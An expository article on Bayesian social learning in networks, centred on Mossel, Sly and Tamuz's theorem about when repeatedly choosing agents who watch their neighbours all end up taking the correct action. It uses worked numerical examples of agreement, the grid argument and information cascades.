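# Learning from neighbours' repeated choices: when does everyone in a network end up choosing correctly?

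## What is the situation, and what counts as learning?

In economics, social learning is the process by which people work out which option is best by watching what others choose. Economists and probabilists study it with models in which each person has a little private information and cannot share it directly. The best-known models date from 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described people who each choose once, in sequence, and may all end up copying an early mistake. In later models, the same people choose repeatedly while watching their neighbours in a social network, so the early choosers have a chance to correct themselves.

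Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (*Econometrica*), illustrate the repeated case with parents who decide every night whether to lay their baby to sleep on its back or on its stomach. Parents can see what other parents do, but presumably learn nothing overnight about whether they chose well. Each family has only its own first hunch and the habits of the families it knows to go on. The question is when that is enough for every family to end up with the right habit, and the paper answers it with a theorem about the shape of the network.

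### The model

The unknown fact is called the state, S. It equals 0 or 1 with probability one half each, and it never changes. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the correct action matches the state. In the example, S = 1 could mean that babies are safer on their backs, and action 1 would be laying the baby on its back.

At the start, each person (an "agent") receives one private signal, a noisy hint about S that nobody else sees, and never receives another. The signals are independent draws from one distribution if S = 0 and from a different one if S = 1. Any signal that can occur under one state can also occur under the other, so no single signal reveals S with certainty.

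A network fixes who observes whom. An agent's neighbours are the people whose past actions she observes, and she may watch someone who does not watch her. Each agent watches a finite number of others, though any number may watch her. Mossel and colleagues also require the network to be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of observation leads from every agent to every other agent. Without some such requirement, learning can fail trivially, because an agent who watches nobody only ever has her own hint.

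In each period 0, 1, 2 and so on, all agents choose an action at the same time, after seeing all their neighbours' earlier choices. In period 0 an agent has only her own signal. In period 1 she also knows her neighbours' first choices, which reflect their signals. In period 2 she knows their second choices, which also reflect what their own neighbours chose first. Information therefore travels one link per period. In a row of 101 people who each watch the person on either side, the signals of the two people at the ends cannot affect the middle person's choice before period 50.

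An agent earns 1 in every period in which her action matches the state and 0 otherwise, but she does not see these payoffs during play. Trying an action therefore reveals nothing directly about it. In "bandit" models, named after slot machines, people see what an option pays and so have a reason to try it out. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021) note in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* that economists commonly leave payoffs unobserved to study learning without that motive.

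Agents care about the future, though less than about the present. If Aₜ is an agent's action in period t, she wants to maximise

(1 − λ) × [ P(A₀ = S) + λ P(A₁ = S) + λ² P(A₂ = S) + … ],

or, in short, (1 − λ) Σ λᵗ P(Aₜ = S). The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor: a payoff shrinks by this factor for each period of delay. All agents share the same λ. The 1 − λ in front makes the weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of her chances of being right, and it too lies between 0 and 1.

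With λ = 0.9 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and the first seven periods together carry a little over half of the total, whereas with λ = 0.5 the first period alone carries half. An agent who is right with probability 0.6 in period 0 and, after watching her neighbours, 0.8 in every later period has a payoff of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78 if λ = 0.9, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70 if λ = 0.5. The more patient agent gains more from what she learns because more of her payoff comes from later periods. An agent with λ = 0 is called myopic and takes whichever action looks best for the current period. An agent with λ above 0 is called forward-looking.

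### Beliefs, and how evidence adds up

An agent's private belief is the probability she gives to S = 1 based on her own signal alone. The two states start out equally likely, so a private belief above one half means that her signal favours 1.

Evidence is easier to combine using the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the odds, log [P(S = 1) / P(S = 0)], given whatever the agent knows. It is zero when she finds both states equally likely, positive when she leans towards 1 and negative when she leans towards 0. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, pieces of evidence that are independent given the state add up on this scale. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey of the field for mathematicians, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) use this to write a group's pooled evidence as the sum of its members' private log-likelihood ratios.

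Suppose that private beliefs are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, so a person who follows her own signal is right 60% of the time. Ann's private belief that S = 1 is 0.65, so her log-likelihood ratio is log(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62, and she chooses 1 in period 0. She watches Ben and Carl, and can assume that both follow their own signals in period 0. Ben chooses 0. People do that with probability 0.6 if S = 0 and 0.4 if S = 1, so his choice adds log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 to Ann's log-likelihood ratio. This lowers it to about 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55 that S = 1, so she still prefers 1. But if Carl also chose 0, her log-likelihood ratio falls to about −0.19, a probability of 0.45, and she switches to 0 in period 1.

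Ann learned only whether Ben's and Carl's private beliefs were above or below one half. Ben would make the same choice with a private belief of 0.49 as with 0.31, although he has much better grounds for it at 0.31. Later choices are also harder to interpret than first ones. If Ben and Carl both watch the same fourth person, their period 1 choices may both reflect that person's hint, and treating them as independent would count it twice. Bayes' rule still gives the right answer, but to apply it Ann has to work out who could have influenced whom. The contribution of her own signal never changes. Mossel and colleagues write her log-likelihood ratio in any period as the value from her signal plus a term that depends only on what she has done and seen since.

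The even spread between 0.3 and 0.7 also satisfies the theorem's no-ties condition, which requires that no single value of the private belief have positive probability. A yes-or-no hint that is right six times in ten would violate it, because the private belief could only be 0.4 or 0.6. An agent who saw one neighbour contradict her would then have a belief of exactly one half and no reason to prefer either action.

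### Equilibrium, and why someone might choose against her own opinion

Ann could infer Ben's signal from his choice only because she knew how he was choosing. If he had planned to pick 0 in period 0 whatever his signal, she would have learned nothing from his choice. So the model has to specify everyone's plans together. A strategy gives an action, possibly randomised, for every period, every private belief and every history of neighbours' choices that an agent might have seen. Mossel and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which no agent can raise her expected discounted payoff by changing only her own strategy. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, including in infinite networks, where the standard existence results do not apply. The game may have several equilibria, and their theorem covers all of them.

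In equilibrium, a myopic agent chooses the action she currently thinks more likely to be right. A forward-looking agent also considers how her choice will affect her neighbours' later choices, because they observe her and she learns from what they do. An unexpected choice might provoke a reaction that tells her more than she would otherwise have found out. She can benefit from this two periods later at the earliest, since her neighbours need one period to react and she can use what she learns from their reaction only in the period after that.

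Suppose Ann thinks action 1 is right with probability 0.6. Choosing 0 instead would lower her chance of being right tonight from 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose the reactions to that choice would also raise her chance of being right from 0.8 to 0.9 in every period from 2 on. With λ = 0.9 she loses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 tonight and gains 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 later, so she should choose 0. With λ = 0.5 she loses 0.1 and gains 0.025, so she should choose 1.

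An agent has no reason to act against her favoured action once she is confident enough that it is correct. If she gives it probability p, acting against it lowers her expected payoff by (1 − λ)(2p − 1). The most she can gain in return is certainty from period 2 on, which adds at most λ²(1 − p). Mossel and colleagues use a bound of this kind in their appendix. The loss exceeds the largest possible gain once p is above 0.6 for λ = 0.5, about 0.90 for λ = 0.9, and about 0.99 for λ = 0.99. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for agents who receive a new signal every period, and their threshold also approaches certainty as agents become more patient.

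It is less clear how often people below the threshold really would act against their opinion. Migrow (2022), in *Strategic Observational Learning*, studied this for two forward-looking players who watch each other, in a variant where the state is a positive or negative number and the players try to match its sign. When the signals treat positive and negative states alike, following one's current opinion is an equilibrium however patient the players are. Once both players have chosen the same action, each knows that the other's evidence points the same way as her own, so learning how strong it is could not change her mind. Without that symmetry, and if the game never ends, following one's current opinion is not an equilibrium for any positive degree of patience. Already in the second period, some players are so close to indifferent that deviating barely lowers their immediate expected payoff,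 and they can expect to learn something from it.

### What counts as learning

In the theorem, an agent learns if, from some period on, every action she takes equals the state S. Learning occurs when all agents learn. Because the definition concerns only actions, an agent can learn without being sure of the state or noticing that she has learned. For example, if laying a baby on its back is correct, a parent who does so every night from the fortieth night on has learned, even if she remains only 95% sure that it is correct.

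Mossel and Tamuz distinguish learning from two weaker properties. Convergence means that an agent's action eventually stops changing. Agreement means that everyone ends up doing the same thing. People could converge without agreeing, and they could all agree on the wrong action. A separate theorem guarantees agreement in this model (in equilibrium, all agents end up with the same action, or the same set of actions, with probability one), so the remaining question is whether the shared choice is correct.

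With finitely many agents, nothing can guarantee that they end up choosing correctly. Any collection of signals that the group might receive when S = 1 could also come up when S = 0, because no signal rules out either state. The agents learn about the state only through the signals, so they would behave the same way in both cases, and they cannot be right in both. With five agents whose signals are each right with probability 0.6, all five signals are wrong about once in a hundred times. With 101 agents, the chance that all the signals are wrong is about 6 in 10⁴¹, which is negligible in practice but still above zero.

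Mossel and colleagues therefore give two definitions. For an infinite network, the probability that all agents learn must equal 1. This is conceivable because infinitely many signals together reveal the state. For example, if people's signals are right 60% of the time, the share of signals that favour 1 settles at 0.6 when S = 1 and at 0.4 when S = 0.

For finite networks they ask for a limit. With the signal distributions, the discount factor and the kind of network allowed all fixed, for every ε > 0 there must be a size n such that on every such network with at least n agents, all of them learn with probability at least 1 − ε. The kind of network that works has a cap on how many people anyone watches and, whenever one agent watches another, a cap on the length of the chain of observation from the watched agent back to the watcher. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012) call this kind of limit asymptotic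 learning in an earlier paper on myopic agents, *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*. The standard is strict in that a single agent stuck on the wrong action counts as a failure, but it does not require a figure for n. The 2015 proof shows that a large enough n exists for each ε without estimating it.

### What the signals could achieve if people pooled them

A useful benchmark for a network is how well the same people could do by pooling their guesses directly. If 101 people, each independently right with probability 0.6, vote on their first guesses, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 11 people it is right about 75% of the time, and with 1,001 it is wrong less than once in a billion votes. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a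 coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make a correct majority more likely. Mossel and colleagues use a general version, in which k independent guesses, each right with probability at least ½ + ε, can be combined so that the probability of error is below e^(−2ε²k). The error therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of guesses, even if each guess is barely better than a coin toss.

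Adding up people's log-likelihood ratios pools their information better than a vote, which counts a weak hint the same as a strong one. If the 101 people have private beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, as in Ann's case, and pool them this way, they are right about 99% of the time.

A large group therefore has enough information to choose correctly, but choices alone may not carry it to everyone. If all 101 people watched each other and followed their own signals in period 0, each of them would have seen the complete vote by period 1. On a sparse network, people learn about distant signals only through other people's decisions, but they can still learn something. Suppose Dana watches Ann but cannot see Ben or Carl, the two people Ann watches. If Ann moves from 1 to 0 in period 1, Dana can infer that Ben and Carl both chose 0, because with beliefs between 0.3 and 0.7, one of them choosing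 0 would not have been enough to change Ann's mind. If Ann had stayed at 1, Dana would have learned much less. Probably at least one of them chose 1, but possibly both chose 0 and Ann's own signal was unusually strong.

The problem would be easier if people announced probabilities instead of picking one of two actions. Mossel and Tamuz show that if the members of a finite group end up agreeing on the exact probability that S = 1, and their signals are independent given the state, that probability is the one they would have reached by pooling all their signals. This can fail without independence. If two people each see a private coin toss and S records whether the tosses differ, both will always say "one half", although together they know the answer. Agreement on one of two actions doesn't guarantee that the choice reflects all the signals. A thousand people can all choose 1 because of a thousand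 signals, or because of five signals and a lot of copying, and it may be impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

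## Can neighbours settle on different actions for ever?

People who settle on different actions cannot all be right, so everyone in a network can end up choosing correctly only if they come to agree. Two friends may start with hints that point in opposite directions and see only each other's choices, never the hints themselves. Under the assumptions of Mossel and colleagues' theorem, they still end up agreeing.

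### Two people with opposite hints

Eva and Finn watch each other in a version of Migrow's two-player game. The state x is an unknown number drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of them receives one signal, equal to x plus a separate error drawn from the same distribution. In every period each chooses +1 or −1 and earns x multiplied by that choice, so the right action is the sign of x. As before, they see no payoffs during play. Both are myopic, so each chooses the sign of their own current estimate of x.

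Eva's signal is 1.2 and Finn's is −1.0. Someone who knew both would estimate x as their sum, 0.2, divided by three, which slightly favours +1. Neither Eva nor Finn knows the sum. In period 0 they follow their own signals, so Eva chooses +1 and Finn chooses −1, and each learns the sign of the other's signal.

In period 1 Eva has to weigh her 1.2 against a signal that she knows only to be negative. There is a cut-off m such that she chooses +1 if her signal is above m and −1 if it is below. At the cut-off her estimate of x is exactly zero, which means that her own signal and her expectation of Finn's cancel:

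m = −E[ Finn's signal | Eva's signal is m, Finn's signal lies in I ],

where I is the interval that Finn's past choices have left open. If Eva's signal is m, then before she looks at his choices Finn's signal is normal with mean m/2 and variance 3/2. (Her signal puts x at m/2 with variance 1/2, and Finn's error adds 1.) For an interval from l to u, the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution gives

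m = −m/2 − σ [φ(a) − φ(b)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)],

with σ = √1.5 ≈ 1.22, a = (l − m/2)/σ and b = (u − m/2)/σ. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. Since m appears on both sides, the equation needs a numerical solution. For period 1, where I is everything below 0, the answer is 0.84. Finn's cut-off is the mirror image, −0.84, because the game treats positive and negative numbers alike.

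Eva's 1.2 is above 0.84, so she stays with +1, and Finn's −1.0 is below −0.84, so he stays with −1. Each now knows more. Finn would have given way if his signal had been between −0.84 and 0, so Eva can rule that range out. Repeating the calculation with the new interval gives the next cut-off, and so on:

| Period | Cut-offs (Eva, Finn) | Eva chooses | Finn chooses | Eva's signal must lie | Finn's signal must lie |
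|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | +1 | −1 | above 0 | below 0 |
| 1 | 0.84, −0.84 | +1 | −1 | above 0.84 | below −0.84 |
| 2 | 1.42, −1.42 | −1 | +1 | between 0.84 and 1.42 | between −1.42 and −0.84 |
| 3 | 1.10, −1.10 | +1 | +1 | between 1.10 and 1.42 | between −1.10 and −0.84 |

Eva and Finn swap actions in period 2. Because Finn did not give way, Eva now expects his signal to be about −1.44, which outweighs her own 1.2. Finn reasons the same way about Eva. Once both have switched, each can tell that the other's signal was less extreme than they had thought, and the cut-offs move back towards zero. Eva's estimates of x over the four periods are 0.60, 0.14, −0.08 and 0.03, and Finn's are −0.50, −0.06, 0.15 and 0.03.

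In period 3 both choose +1, the action that their pooled signals favour, and they never switch again. Eva can infer from Finn's choice that his signal is above −1.10, and hers is above 1.10, so she knows the sum is positive. Finn can reason the same way. Migrow proves more generally that once two myopic players who watch each other choose the same action in the same period, they choose it in every later period.

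With these distributions Eva and Finn disagree in period 0 one time in three, and they still disagree in period 1 about 16% of the time. As long as they disagree, each new cut-off falls inside the interval where Eva's signal could still lie and removes part of it, so the interval shrinks towards a single point. Finn's interval is always the mirror image of Eva's, so they could disagree for ever only if his signal were exactly minus hers. Two continuously distributed signals match like that with probability zero. With signals of 1.2 and −1.1999 they would disagree for longer than with 1.2 and −1.0, but they would eventually agree.

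### Copying a neighbour

This method does not carry over to a larger network. Eva could work out Finn's cut-off because she had seen everything he had. If Finn also watched a third person, Eva would not know what that person had chosen, so she would not know what to infer from Finn's refusal to switch. The problem is harder still if agents are forward-looking, because they may choose an action as an experiment.

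The general proof uses a cruder idea, that in the long run an agent can do at least as well as anyone she observes. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) calls this the imitation principle. If Ann watches Ben, she can always do tonight what he did last night. So if Ben is eventually right 90% of the time, Ann can be too, even if she doesn't know why he chooses as he does.

Copying does little to rule out lasting differences between neighbours' actions, though, if agents might keep acting against their own opinions in order to learn. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *Informational externalities and emergence of consensus*, proved that this motive to experiment eventually disappears in a broad class of games where people affect each other only through the information their actions reveal. In the present model, their result means that any action an agent takes infinitely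 often is optimal given everything she eventually learns.

With two actions, the argument starts from the probability that Ann gives to S = 1. The average of the values it might take tomorrow equals its value today, because otherwise she should revise it already. Her probabilities therefore form a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. Suppose that her confidence in action 1 settles at 0.8 and that λ = 0.9. Each time she chooses 0 instead, she gives up 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 of expected payoff. In return she gets only information, which is worth at most 0.9 times the further rise in confidence that she expects. That expected rise shrinks to zero as her probability settles. Once it is below 0.06/0.9, or about 0.067, the information is worth less than the payoff she gives up, so she chooses 0 only finitely many times.

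The same argument works if her confidence settles at 0.51, although the loss is then only 0.002 a time and the experiments may go on for much longer. It fails only at exactly one half, where acting against her opinion costs nothing because she has no opinion. The result of Rosenberg and colleagues therefore covers opinions far weaker than the 90% or so that rules out experiments at once for λ = 0.9, but it doesn't put a date on the last experiment. (Their paper also gives the exact rate at which experimentation decays.)

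They also show that if Ann observes Ben, and Ben takes some action infinitely often, then that action is optimal for Ann too, given everything she eventually learns.

To see why, suppose that Ann watches Ben, Ben watches Carl and Carl watches Ann. By the imitation principle, Ann is right in the long run at least as often as Ben, Ben at least as often as Carl, and Carl at least as often as Ann, so all three are right equally often. Now suppose that 10% of the time Ben settled on an action that Ann, with all her information, thought only 30% likely to be correct. She could take the opposite action in those cases and copy him the rest of the time. She would then be right more often than Ben by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04, which contradicts the equality. In a strongly connected network every link lies on a loop like this one, because a chain of observation always leads back from the person watched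 to the watcher. Each loop is finite, so the argument also holds in an infinite network. Rosenberg and colleagues stated their theorems for finitely many agents, and Mossel and colleagues checked that the proofs also hold for a countably infinite number.

Together, the two results rule out lasting disagreement between neighbours except when there is indifference. Suppose Ann ends up choosing 1 every night and Ben, whom she watches, ends up choosing 0. Action 1 is optimal for Ann because she takes it infinitely often, and 0 is optimal for her because Ben takes it infinitely often. Both can be optimal only if she thinks they are equally likely to be right.

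Even so, people who aren't neighbours can disagree without being indifferent, because indifference between two neighbours need not spread to anyone else. The survey describes four people of whom the middle two disagree and are indifferent. Each of the outer two sees only the neighbour next to her, doesn't know that he is indifferent, and has no reason to think that anyone further along disagrees. So the outer two can hold opposite views and both be quite confident. Mueller-Frank, in *A General Framework for Rational Learning in Social Networks*, proved a similar point for a wide class of decision rules. If learning ends in finite time, every action that an agent is left with is optimal for all her neighbours, but indifference between neighbours doesn't imply indifference across the network.

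His result requires the rule to be "union consistent". Roughly, if an action is best in one case and also best in another, it must be best for someone who knows only that one of the two cases holds. Maximising expected payoff satisfies this condition. Under the more general rules in Mueller-Frank's published version, neighbours can settle on different actions without being indifferent between them, so whether disagreement implies indifference depends partly on how agents choose.

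### Why nobody settles while exactly undecided

Mossel and colleagues close the gap with the no-ties condition. They use the split of Ann's log-likelihood ratio in period t into her own signal's part and a part for what she has done and seen since:

Zₜ = Z₀ + Yₜ.

Yₜ is the logarithm of how much more likely Ann's neighbours' choices are if S = 1 than if S = 0, given her own choices. Zₜ settles and Z₀ is fixed, so Yₜ also settles at some value Y. Ann is undecided in the limit exactly when Z₀ = −Y.

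If Y were independent of Ann's signal, the proof would be complete, because under the no-ties condition Z₀ equals any given number with probability zero. But Ann's signal affects her choices, her neighbours react to her choices, and Y depends on their reactions. So Y could in principle vary with Z₀ in exactly the way that makes the two cancel.

Ann's neighbours react only to what she does, so if two different signals lead her to the same choices, everyone else responds in the same way. Once everyone's strategies are fixed, Ann's full sequence of actions and the other agents' signals therefore determine Y, and her own signal affects Y only through her actions.

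If we fix one sequence of actions for Ann, say 1, 0, 0 and then 1 for ever, and also fix the other agents' signals, then −Y is a single number. Given the state, Ann's signal is independent of the others', so Z₀ equals that number with probability zero. This holds whatever the others' signals are, so the probability that Ann follows this sequence and ends up undecided is zero.

If Ann eventually sticks to one action, her sequence of actions is a finite beginning followed by the same action for ever. Such sequences can be put in a list (they are countable). For each one, the probability that Ann follows it and remains exactly undecided is zero, and a countable sum of zeros is zero. So with probability one, Ann does not settle on one action while remaining exactly undecided.

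This step fails when signals are discrete, because a neighbour's opposing hint can exactly cancel Ann's own. In their paper on myopic agents, Mossel and colleagues give an example where such ties prevent agreement.

The actions an agent takes infinitely often are exactly those that are optimal for her in the limit. If Ann observes Ben, any action he takes infinitely often is also optimal for her in the limit, so she takes it infinitely often too. In a strongly connected network, chains of observation run from Ann to every other agent and back, so all agents take the same set of actions infinitely often. This holds with probability one in any equilibrium, whether the network is finite or infinite, and however many people each agent observes.

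If the shared set contains both actions, everyone goes on switching between 0 and 1 for ever, and their beliefs approach exactly one half. Mossel and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that this has probability zero, but they could not prove it. The counting step fails here because there are uncountably many sequences that switch for ever, so their total probability need not be zero even if each has probability zero. An endless string of 0s and 1s can also carry as much detail as a real number. Ann's choices could in principle reveal her signal more and more precisely, and her neighbours' responses could tend towards cancelling it exactly. Nobody has an example of this under the no-ties condition, and it would be strange behaviour, but the proof of learning has to allow for it.

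### Where the agreement results came from

The idea that rational people cannot go on disagreeing goes back to Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The paper shows that two people who start from the same prior probabilities but receive different information must assign equal probabilities to an event once those probabilities are common knowledge, however that came about. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

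If it is common knowledge that Eva's probability is 0.7, then it is 0.7 in every situation that this shared knowledge leaves open, whatever she has privately seen, so the average over those situations is also 0.7. If Finn's probability were commonly known to be 0.6, the same average would have to be 0.6, which is a contradiction.

Aumann did not explain how people get to that point. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis did so in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), in which two people take turns announcing their probabilities and revising them until they match. If Eva and Finn announced their estimates of x, Eva's 0.60 would reveal that her signal was 1.2, Finn's −0.50 would reveal that his was −1.0, and in the next round both would say 0.067. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki extended the result in *Communication, Consensus, and Knowledge* (1990) to groups whose members hear only from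 some of the others.

In all of this work people exchange probabilities. Actions reveal much less, so agreement on actions is weaker. In *Don't Bet on It* (1983), James Sebenius and Geanakoplos proved a theorem close to Aumann's, but for actions. It says that people whose best actions are common knowledge must have the same best action. In *Bayesian learning in social networks*, Gale and Kariv (2003) then studied people on a network who choose repeatedly and see only their neighbours' choices. They concluded that, if the network is suitably connected, everyone's actions become the same in finite time with probability one, though beliefs may still differ.

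From period 4 on, Eva's estimate of x stays at 0.079 and Finn's at 0.084, because both choose +1 whatever their exact signals are. Both estimates differ from the pooled estimate of 0.067.

In Gale and Kariv's model, agents are myopic, and neighbours who settle on different actions must be indifferent between them. The model is more general than that of Mossel and colleagues because it has no separate state, and the value of each action can depend on everyone's signals in any way. According to Mossel and Tamuz, Rosenberg and colleagues corrected an error in Gale and Kariv's proof and extended the theorem to forward-looking agents.

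Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2024) published a two-page *Corrigendum* correcting the condition that one of the 2009 paper's results requires. When there are only two actions, both facts used to show agreement follow directly from beliefs settling down and from copying around a loop, so they do not depend on how that condition is worded.

### Agreement on the wrong action

Eva and Finn agreed on the action that their pooled signals favoured, and Migrow shows that myopic players always do so in the symmetric version of the game. This is the best possible result for two people, but it still isn't very good. Given signals of 1.2 and −1.0, the probability that x is positive is only about 55%. Over all the signals they might receive, Eva and Finn end up choosing the right action about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who relies on her own signal alone.

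The agreement theorem gives only a lower bound on how often the action that everyone ends up choosing is correct. Since every agent could simply follow her own signal for ever, that action is right at least as often as a single signal. If private beliefs are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the bound is 60%. The proof doesn't depend on the number of people, so the bound is the same for a network of five or five million. A hundred people with such signals would be right about 97% of the time if they pooled them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

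Agreement on probabilities would reveal much more than agreement on an action, since it pools all the independent signals. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, note that agreement on an action is in general not enough for learning, even if it is common knowledge. The counterexamples they know of typically involve a small group whose opinions outweigh everyone else's.

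The exception is when signals can be arbitrarily strong, so that private beliefs can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Someone who is privately 99.9% sure of the opposite will go along with the rest only if she can infer even stronger evidence from their choices, and a large group contains many such people. Common knowledge of the best action then does imply that a large group is almost certainly right, however its members came to agree. When signals are weaker, with private beliefs between 0.3 and 0.7 for example, even modest evidence from others' choices is enough to override anyone's private belief, so the group's agreement by itself is weak evidence that it is right.

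Gale and Kariv had already asked whether the common action would be the one people would choose if all the signals were public, and wrote that "there is no reason why this should be the case".

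## Why does agreement across a large network point to the truth?

A shared action is weak evidence if everyone may have copied it from the same few people. But agreement across a large enough network must include people too far apart to have influenced each other. If two such people nearly always choose the same action, either they would have chosen it whatever their signals were, or their choices match because both depend on the state. Mossel and colleagues introduce their theorem with a network where this idea leads to a proof in a few steps.

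### Two strangers on an endless grid

Suppose families live at the crossings of an infinite street grid. Each family watches its four nearest neighbours, and they watch it back. Private beliefs are again spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, so a single signal is right 60% of the time. The example covers only symmetric equilibria, in which everyone plays the same strategy.

By the agreement theorem, all families end up with the same action, if we set aside for now the possibility that they all keep switching for ever. So each family eventually stops switching. The period in which it stops is random, but has the same distribution for every family, because the grid and the strategies look the same from every crossing. We can therefore pick a period T so late that, whichever state holds, any given family has settled by then with probability at least 0.99. Infinitely many families may still be unsettled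 at T, because the grid is infinite, but the argument uses only two families.

Suppose Gina and Hugo live more than 2T steps apart. Information travels one link per period, so Gina's action in period T can depend only on the signals of people within T steps of her. If T is 100, that is 20,201 people, including Gina. Hugo's action can likewise depend only on the signals of people within T steps of him, and nobody is in both groups. Given the state, the two groups' signals are independent, so the two actions are too. If agents randomise, they do so independently of each other, so the actions are still independent. The independence holds only given the state, because both groups' signals tend to point towards the truth.

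Yet Gina and Hugo choose the same action in period T with probability at least 0.98. Each has settled by then with probability 0.99, and once both have settled they agree.

Now let q be the probability that Gina chooses 1 in period T, given the state. By symmetry it is also Hugo's. Two independent choices differ when one person picks 1 and the other picks 0, which has probability 2q(1 − q). Hence

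2q(1 − q) ≤ 0.02, or q(1 − q) ≤ 0.01,

and solving the quadratic shows that q is either at most about 0.0101 or at least about 0.9899. It's the same with coins. Two people tossing separate but identical coins can match 98% of the time only if the coins nearly always land on the same side.

This holds in each state separately, which leaves four cases:

| Gina's action if S = 1 | Gina's action if S = 0 | How often she is right, averaged over the states |
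|---|---|---|
| nearly always 1 | nearly always 0 | about 1 |
| nearly always 1 | nearly always 1 | about 1/2 |
| nearly always 0 | nearly always 0 | about 1/2 |
| nearly always 0 | nearly always 1 | about 0 |

"About" means within roughly 0.01. The action that Gina settles on is optimal given everything she has learned, including her own signal, so it is right at least 60% of the time. She has settled by period T with probability 0.99, so her action in that period is right at least 59% of the time. This rules out every case except the one in the top row, so she is right about 99% of the time.

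The same argument works for any probability below 1, not just 99%. For example, with a later T, by which each family has settled with probability 0.9999, Gina is right at least 99.99% of the time. In the long run she does at least as well as in any single period, because she remembers what she chose then. The probability that she settles on the right action is therefore above every number below 1, so it must be 1. Everyone else settles on the same action, so all agents learn.

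### How much a single signal is worth

The last step needs signals that are better than a coin toss, but it doesn't matter by how much. Mossel and colleagues write the accuracy of one signal as

½ + ½ d_TV(μ₀, μ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the distributions of the signal when S = 0 and when S = 1. The symbol d_TV stands for their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

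Suppose a parent's only hint is a remark by a neighbour's grandmother, who says "back", "stomach" or "not sure". If S = 1, so that babies are safer on their backs, the probabilities of the three answers are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If S = 0, they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of "back" differs by 0.3 between the two states, and no other event differs by more, so the total variation distance is 0.3. A parent who guesses from the hint is therefore right 65% of the time. A direct calculation gives the same number, because if S = 1 the parent hears "back" half the time and guesses correctly in half of the "not sure" cases, and 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

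The formula comes from finding the best way to use a signal. Suppose the agent chooses 1 when the signal falls in some set E and 0 otherwise. She is then right with probability ½ μ₁(E) + ½ (1 − μ₀(E)) = ½ + ½ (μ₁(E) − μ₀(E)). The best E maximises μ₁(E) − μ₀(E), and this maximum is the total variation distance. With private beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the best E is "belief above one half", which has probability 0.6 if S = 1 and 0.4 if S = 0. The distance is 0.2, so the agent is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.2 = 60%.

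Suppose instead that a signal is right only 50.1% of the time. Then the T used above is too early, because Gina's action in period T could be right as little as 49.1% of the time, which no longer rules out the two cases near one half. If we choose a later T, by which each family has settled with probability 0.9999, Gina is right at least 50.09% of the time. In the cases near one half she would be right at most 50.01% of the time, so again only accuracy near 1 is left. Weaker signals require a later T, but since the grid is infinite, there are always people more than 2T steps apart.

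### Families that never settle

The agreement theorem allows everyone to keep switching between 0 and 1 for ever. Mossel and colleagues ignore this possibility in their account of the grid, but the full proof handles it by defining a verdict for the whole network. The verdict is 0 if everyone settles on 0, and 1 if everyone settles on 1 or nobody settles. Every agent can eventually guess the verdict with as small a chance of error as we like, because her own sequence of actions determines it.

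On the grid, we can replace Gina's and Hugo's actions in period T with their best guesses of the verdict in period T. The guesses are independent given the state and almost always equal, so the state must almost completely determine the verdict. The verdict is right at least as often as a single signal, so it equals S with probability 1.

The same argument would apply if we had defined the verdict as 0 when nobody settles, so both versions equal S with probability 1. Since the two versions differ whenever nobody settles, endless switching has probability zero on this network.

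### What the argument needs from the network

The argument relies on the grid always having people too far away to have been influenced, and on the network looking the same from every position.

The sameness matters because it gives us one T for all families. Suppose instead that people took longer to settle the further out they lived. By the time Gina and Hugo had both settled, information might have had time to travel between them, and moving Hugo further away would only make him settle later. Then no pair of people would be both settled and independent.

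A network is transitive if it looks the same from every node. The argument works for symmetric equilibria on any infinite, connected, transitive network, such as an endless row of people who each watch the people on either side. Most networks are not transitive, so the general theorem needs a substitute for this property.

### Why a queue can go wrong

Signals too weak to settle the matter for any one person cause much more trouble when people choose only once, in sequence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that people in this setting end up copying others instead of using their own information, and that the outcome is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out a version with yes-or-no signals in which everyone sees all earlier choices.

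Suppose the signals are right 60% of the time and people toss a coin when undecided. The first person follows her signal. If she chooses 1 and the second person's signal also favours 1, he chooses 1. If his signal favours 0, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. Now suppose both have chosen 1 and the third person's signal favours 0. The first choice multiplies the odds of S = 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The second multiplies them by only 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14, because it may have come from a coin toss. The third person's own signal divides them by 1.5. The probability that S = 1 is then about 0.53, so she chooses 1 against her signal.

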